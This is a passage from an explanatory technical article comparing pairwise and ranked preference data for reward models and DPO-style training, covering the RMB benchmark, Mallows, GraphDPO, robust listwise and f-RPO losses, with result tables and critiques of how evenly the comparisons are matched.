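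NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset also consists of pairs. Wang and colleagues blame the weaknesses of earlier human-labeled datasets on simple prompts, responses from weak models and limited checks on labelers' work. By their account, these problems affected datasets in both formats, including OpenAssistant, which asked volunteers for rankings, and Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which contains pairs.

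Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that a reward model can reach the top of the benchmarks without any rankings. This isn't evidence that pairs are better, because its starting models were newer than Starling's and its data was different.

### Pairwise accuracy and picking the best

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model scores the better response in a pair higher. Developers often use reward models for the harder task of picking the best of many responses, where overrating a single response can lead to the wrong choice.

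Suppose a reward model's random errors on A, B, C and D follow Plackett-Luce with the rewards in the running example. The model would order 86% of the pairs correctly on average but put A first only 66% of the time. Guessing also scores lower with more options.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with both pairwise and best-of-N tests, covering 49 kinds of request with responses from 14 language models. In the best-of-N test, the reward model is given a winner and at least two losers, and passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. RewardBench 2 (2025) uses a similar format for most of its tasks, with one correct response in each set of four.

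The next table compares Starling-RM-34B with four other reward models on RMB.

| Reward model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 62.7% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 78.2% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 56.3% |
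| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 78.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 49.7% |

The table shows no consistent sign that training on rankings makes a reward model especially good at picking the best response. If it did, Starling's score should fall less than the other models' between the pairwise and best-of-N tests. On helpfulness it falls more, by 17 points compared with 14 to 16. On harmlessness it falls less, by 12 points compared with 15 to 17, though its higher pairwise accuracy would partly account for a smaller drop.

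Starling had two other advantages in this comparison. It is more than four times as large as the other models, and it learned from GPT-4's preferences, which should help it on a benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo labeled. In samples that Zhou and colleagues checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

There is no strong theoretical reason to expect a large advantage either. In the running example, both methods put about the same emphasis on getting the top response right. The first pick accounts for 47% of the Plackett-Luce loss at the true rewards. When the developer splits the same ranking into pairs, the three pairs won by A account for 48%.

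Researchers also disagree about which test better predicts how useful a reward model will be. Zhou and colleagues used reward models to select responses on other benchmarks and found that best-of-N scores predicted the results better than pairwise accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 12 measures against the performance of language models after training. LMArena's post about the same project, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, reports that simple pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted how much people liked the trained models.

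Both findings can be right, because the projects used reward models differently. Zhou and colleagues used them to choose among finished responses, which a best-of-N test measures directly. The LMArena project used them to prepare data for DPO, which learns from pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found a similar difference between best-of-N selection and training with PPO. Developers should therefore test a reward model the way it will be used, whatever the format of its training labels.

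To test whether training on rankings improves best-of-N selection, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same rankings, one with the Plackett-Luce loss and the other on all pairs, with each prompt's pairs kept together. If one model passes and the other fails on 20% of the test lists, detecting a two-point difference in best-of-N accuracy takes about 2,000 lists.

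## Training language models directly on ranked lists

Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually trains a language model on pairs, with no separate reward model. Researchers have adapted it to rankings and best-of-k choices, and most report better results than with pairs. However, few of their comparisons use the same data and computing time for both formats.

### From pairs to lists

DPO scores each response by how much training has changed its probability:

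$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in the penalized objective for reinforcement learning, and the starting model behind $\rho$ is also called the reference model. At the optimum of that objective, the score equals the reward plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in comparisons, so DPO can replace the reward with $s$ in the Bradley-Terry loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 2 for response A means that training has made A $e^{20}$ times as likely. If A has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is an increase of about 10% in the probability of each token.

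The Plackett-Luce formula also depends only on differences in reward, so the same substitution works for lists. If the labeler names response $b$ as the best of $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} - s_b$$

If the labeler ranks the top $m$ responses, we number those in order and put the unranked ones after them. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}m} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \log \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j} - s_i \Big)$$

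Setting $m = 1$ gives the best-of-k loss, and $m = k-1$ covers a full ranking. With two responses, both formulas reduce to ordinary DPO. All scores start at zero, so in the running example the losses are:

| Label | Loss before training | Loss when scores equal the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| A is best of four | 1.386 | 0.420 |
| A first, B second | 2.485 | 0.769 |
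| A, B, C, D | 3.178 | 0.896 |

Because only differences in score count, training can make all four responses less likely, as long as A loses the least.

Two early methods, PRO and LiPO, now often serve as baselines. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PRO as a Plackett-Luce loss on ordered lists. LiPO borrows from research on how search engines rank results. It compares pairs within the list and gives more weight to those whose order most affects the quality of the whole ranking. Both methods assume a strict order from best to worst.

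### The Mallows model and ranked choices

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, a general method for turning a model of how people choose into a DPO-style loss. The version that uses the multinomial logit model, economists' term for the softmax formula for a single pick, gives the two listwise losses above.

The other version uses a Mallows model, which assumes that people report rankings near one central ranking more often than rankings far from it. Each extra unit of distance multiplies a ranking's probability by $\phi$, a number between 0 and 1. Tang and Feng use a distance that penalizes mistakes near the top more heavily. Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C, D and $\phi = 0.5$. Swapping C and D adds 1 to the distance, so A, B, D, C is half as likely as the central ranking. Swapping A and B instead adds 3, so B, A, C, D is one eighth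 as likely as the central ranking.

With this distance, the probability that someone picks response $i$ as the best of $k$ is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{k-1}}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of responses in the set that the central ranking places above $i$. For the four responses, this gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Only the order matters, not the size of the gaps. In a pairwise comparison, A would beat B two times in three, and it would beat the much worse D equally often.

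The exact loss counts how many responses score above the labeler's choice. A count changes in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mallows}} = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq b} \sigma(s_i - s_b)$$

They estimate $\phi$ for each prompt from how uncertain the language model is about its next tokens. Prompts on which the model is more certain get more weight.

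When a label strongly contradicts the model's current scores, the smoothed Mallows loss has a much smaller slope than the DPO loss. If the losing response leads by 4 points, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The slope of the smoothed Mallows term is 0.018, compared with 0.25 when the two scores are equal. Training is therefore less sensitive to wrong labels, but confident mistakes by the language model are harder to correct.

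### Results for ranked choices

For the experiments, each language model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model then ranked the five responses to each prompt. The pairwise methods used only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses for training.

The next table compares the Mallows top-2 version with DPO and with SimPO, a pairwise variant that scores responses by average log-probability per token. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and its win rate is how often the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, picks the model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

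| Starting model | Measure | DPO | SimPO | Mallows top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval win rate | 40.2% | 38.8% | 53.0% |
| | Length-controlled | 41.2% | 44.2% | 42.0% |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval win rate | 56.1% | 47.2% | 59.8% |
| | Length-controlled | 58.0% | 54.1% | 55.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 59.9% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval win rate | 19.9% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
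| | Length-controlled | 23.3% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 16.8% | 19.3% | 16.9% |

The Mallows method has the highest uncorrected win rate on all three models. After the length correction, a pairwise method does best on Llama and Gemma. On Llama, the correction lowers the Mallows result by 11 points and raises DPO's by one, so longer answers probably account for much of the original lead. The listwise advantage on Arena-Hard also depends on the judge. When Tang and Feng used GPT-5-mini instead, the Llama model scored 25.8% with Mallows top-2, 25.9% with DPO and 27.4% with the Mallows loss on pairs.

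The Llama results also show how much of the gain comes from the loss and how much from the label. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval win rate, with the length-controlled rate in parentheses.

| Loss | Best against worst | Best of 5 | Top 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce | 40.2% (41.2%) | 48.1% (41.3%) | 47.7% (40.1%) |
| Mallows | 48.7% (39.3%) | 51.2% (39.2%) | 53.0% (42.0%) |

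Changing the loss while keeping the same pairs raises the uncorrected rate by 8.5 points. Then moving from pairs to top-2 labels raises it by another 4.3 points. With the Plackett-Luce loss, identifying a second-best response does not raise the rate.

Longer rankings didn't help either. With the Mallows loss, ranking the top three gave 52.6% and ranking all five gave 51.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences from the top-2 result could be due to chance. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and add noise.

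They also trained DPO on all seven pairs that a top-2 label implies. This did worse than training on one pair, with a win rate of 38.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 33.0%, and it took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. The long training time suggests that the seven pairs were treated as separate examples, as in OpenAI's overfitted reward model, so the result doesn't show that splitting a ranking loses important information. Keeping each prompt's pairs together would be a fairer test.

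### Preference graphs for tied responses

Many machine-checked labels contain ties. If three of eight answers to a math problem are correct, a strict ranking must order those three arbitrarily, and the model then trains on differences that don't exist.

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed GraphDPO, which treats the responses as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each response to every strictly worse one. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response that beats at least one other has the loss

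$$\ell_i = \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{s_j}\Big) - s_i$$

and training averages these losses. If B and C tie in the running example, A competes against B, C and D, while B and C each compete only against D. Without ties, the result is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by $k-1$.

The experiments used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which produced eight responses per prompt during training. A program checked answers to the math problems in GSM8K and MATH-500, and ranked responses to the programming problems in APPS by the share of tests they passed. DPO used the best and worst of the same eight responses.

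| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

Adding a known correct solution to each graph raised GraphDPO's results by another 0.3 to 1.5 points.

GraphDPO did best on every test, but training on strictly ordered lists was not consistently better than training on pairs. PRO roughly matched DPO on MATH-500 and APPS despite using four times as many responses. The two mathematics tests involve no real rankings, since every answer is either right or wrong. GraphDPO's advantage on those tests comes from comparing each correct answer with all the incorrect ones and ignoring ties.

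A test with only two responses per prompt supports the explanation about ties. In this setting, GraphDPO uses the DPO loss when one answer is right and the other wrong, and has no preference loss when they tie. It scored 88.8% on GSM8K, while PRO scored 86.7%. The two methods have the same preference loss when only one answer is right, so the gap probably comes from how they handle ties. However, this comparison used only one training run per method.

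The same test suggests that the DPO baseline was weak. GraphDPO with two responses matched PRO with eight, and it beat the DPO baseline by 1.7 points even though DPO's pair came from eight responses. With good handling of ties, training on pairs may therefore work as well as some listwise methods.

GraphDPO improved to 92.0% with four responses per prompt, but gained only 0.4 points more with eight. Part of the improvement may come from having more prompts with both a correct and an incorrect response. If each response were correct 81% of the time, independently of the others, 31% of prompts would have both kinds with two responses, and 57% would with four.

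### Training for wrong rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, published in July, address rankings that are wrong because of careless labelers, near-ties or reward model errors. Their loss mixes the observed ranking with the worst possible one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{observed ranking}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{worst ranking})$$

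The setting $\lambda$ is how much probability the method allows to shift away from the observed ranking. The paper proves that the worst ranking is always the current scores sorted from lowest to highest, so finding it doesn't require checking all $k!$ orders. In the running example, setting $\lambda = 0.05$ raises the loss at the true rewards from 0.896 to 1.26.

The second term discourages extreme scores. For a pair, the loss is lowest when the winner's score exceeds the loser's by $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, or 2.9 for $\lambda = 0.05$, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap.

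Wu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback's four-response lists, which have AI-written scores. They damaged the training rankings by either swapping the two closest neighbors or moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured how well each model's scores matched undamaged rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random orders. The robust column uses $\lambda = 0.05$.

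| Model | Training rankings | Pairs (DPO) | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Undamaged | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| | All with close neighbors swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| | All with a false winner | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| | All with close neighbors swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| | All with a false winner | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

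On undamaged rankings, training on pairs worked slightly better for the small model, and training on lists worked better for the large one. Lists had a clear advantage when every ranking had a false winner, though that is an extreme case. The advantage makes sense because the other three responses are still in the right order, and a comparison between the supposed winner and a rejected response leaves that order out.

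In a second experiment, the model generated new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the correction, GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 23.8% of the time after training on lists of four and 25.0% after training on pairs. With the correction at $\lambda = 0.05$, the rates rose to 28.9% for lists and 27.7% for pairs. The correction made more difference than the number of responses. The best value of $\lambda$ varied with model size.

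### Separating higher-ranked from lower-ranked responses

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) treats preference training as separating two collections of responses, winners and losers. A divergence measures how different the two collections are. Earlier work had applied this idea to pairs. The paper's method, f-RPO, extends it to rankings by letting a response belong to both collections, in proportions that depend on its rank.

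For a ranking of four, their weights are:

| Response | Share of winners | Share of losers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.08 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.28 | -0.11 |
| D | 0 | 0.64 | -0.64 |

With total variation as the divergence, the loss is $-\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(s_i)$, where $w_i$ is the difference in the last column. Training raises the scores of A and B and lowers those of C and D. Unlike the Plackett-Luce loss, this loss changes when the same constant is added to every score, because $\sigma$ is applied to each score separately.

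Haldar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the best scores never reverse the true order, though the proof allows ties. If a model trained only on this list, the total variation loss would keep falling as the scores of A and B both rose without limit, so the loss would not preserve a fixed gap between them.

In the main tests, five model setups generated the responses and a Skywork reward model ranked them. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred a trained model's responses to those of its starting model, with no correction for response length.

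| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 55.3% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL (another divergence) | 70.1% | 51.2% | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Mallows | 58.8% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% |
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5% | 48.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |

The f-RPO losses did better than the other listwise losses, but this test included no pairwise method, so it can't show whether the same divergences would have worked as well on pairs.

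The rankings were also unusually clear because Haldar and colleagues kept only the 2,279 of 3,854 prompts where every two adjacent responses in the ranking differed by at least 0.5 in reward. Before this filtering, the weakest of the five setups ranked last 80% of the time, so a model could learn part of the ranking just by recognizing that setup's style.

### How fair the comparisons with pairs are

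None of these experiments used rankings made by people. Adding a response to a list requires only some extra computing time with an automatic ranker, whereas a human ranker has to read it. A reward model also scores every list by the same standard. Its errors can be systematic, but they don't come from the fatigue, carelessness or changing attention that may affect the lower places in a human ranking.

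The experiments also differ in what they hold equal between pairs and lists:

| Experiment | Source of the order | Pairwise baseline | What differs besides the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | Reward model | Best and worst of 5 | Lists use 2.5 times as many responses in training and take 3.5 hours instead of 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Answer checks and program tests | Best and worst of 8 | Lists use four times as many responses in training |
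| Wu and colleagues, new responses | Reward model | 2 new responses | Lists use twice as many responses per prompt |
| Haldar and colleagues | Reward model | Pairs from rankings of 5 | Little, since the number of training steps is the same |

Tang and Feng report that their Mallows top-2 method reached about the same AlpacaEval performance as DPO with roughly 40% of the training data. Both methods used about the same number of responses in total, because Mallows top-2 used five per prompt and DPO used two. At the speeds they report, training would take about 1.4 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO. By this rough comparison, the two methods performed about equally per hour of training, although lists still have an advantage when prompts are scarce.

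Pairing the best response with the worst may also handicap the pairwise methods, because *AIR* found that moderate score gaps worked better. Choosing pairs with moderate gaps and high scores, and mixing responses from the model in training with responses from other models, raised the average benchmark result by 2.5 points. The listwise papers don't compare their methods with pairs selected this way.

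Haldar and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison of pairs and lists. Each training step used either 16 rankings of five or 160 pairs, the number of pairs in 16 such rankings. They used Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well each model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's rankings.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
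| Starting model | 0.031 | -0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce on lists | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Training on rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss instead of on pairs improved the correlation by only 0.005 to 0.014, and the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was within the margin of error. Switching from Plackett-Luce to the reverse KL loss, with the same rankings, added 0.03 to 0.11. But a model that matches the rankings better doesn't always identify the best response more often. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Plackett-Luce put the top response first 30.5% of the time, compared with 29.8% for reverse KL and 28.4% for total variation.
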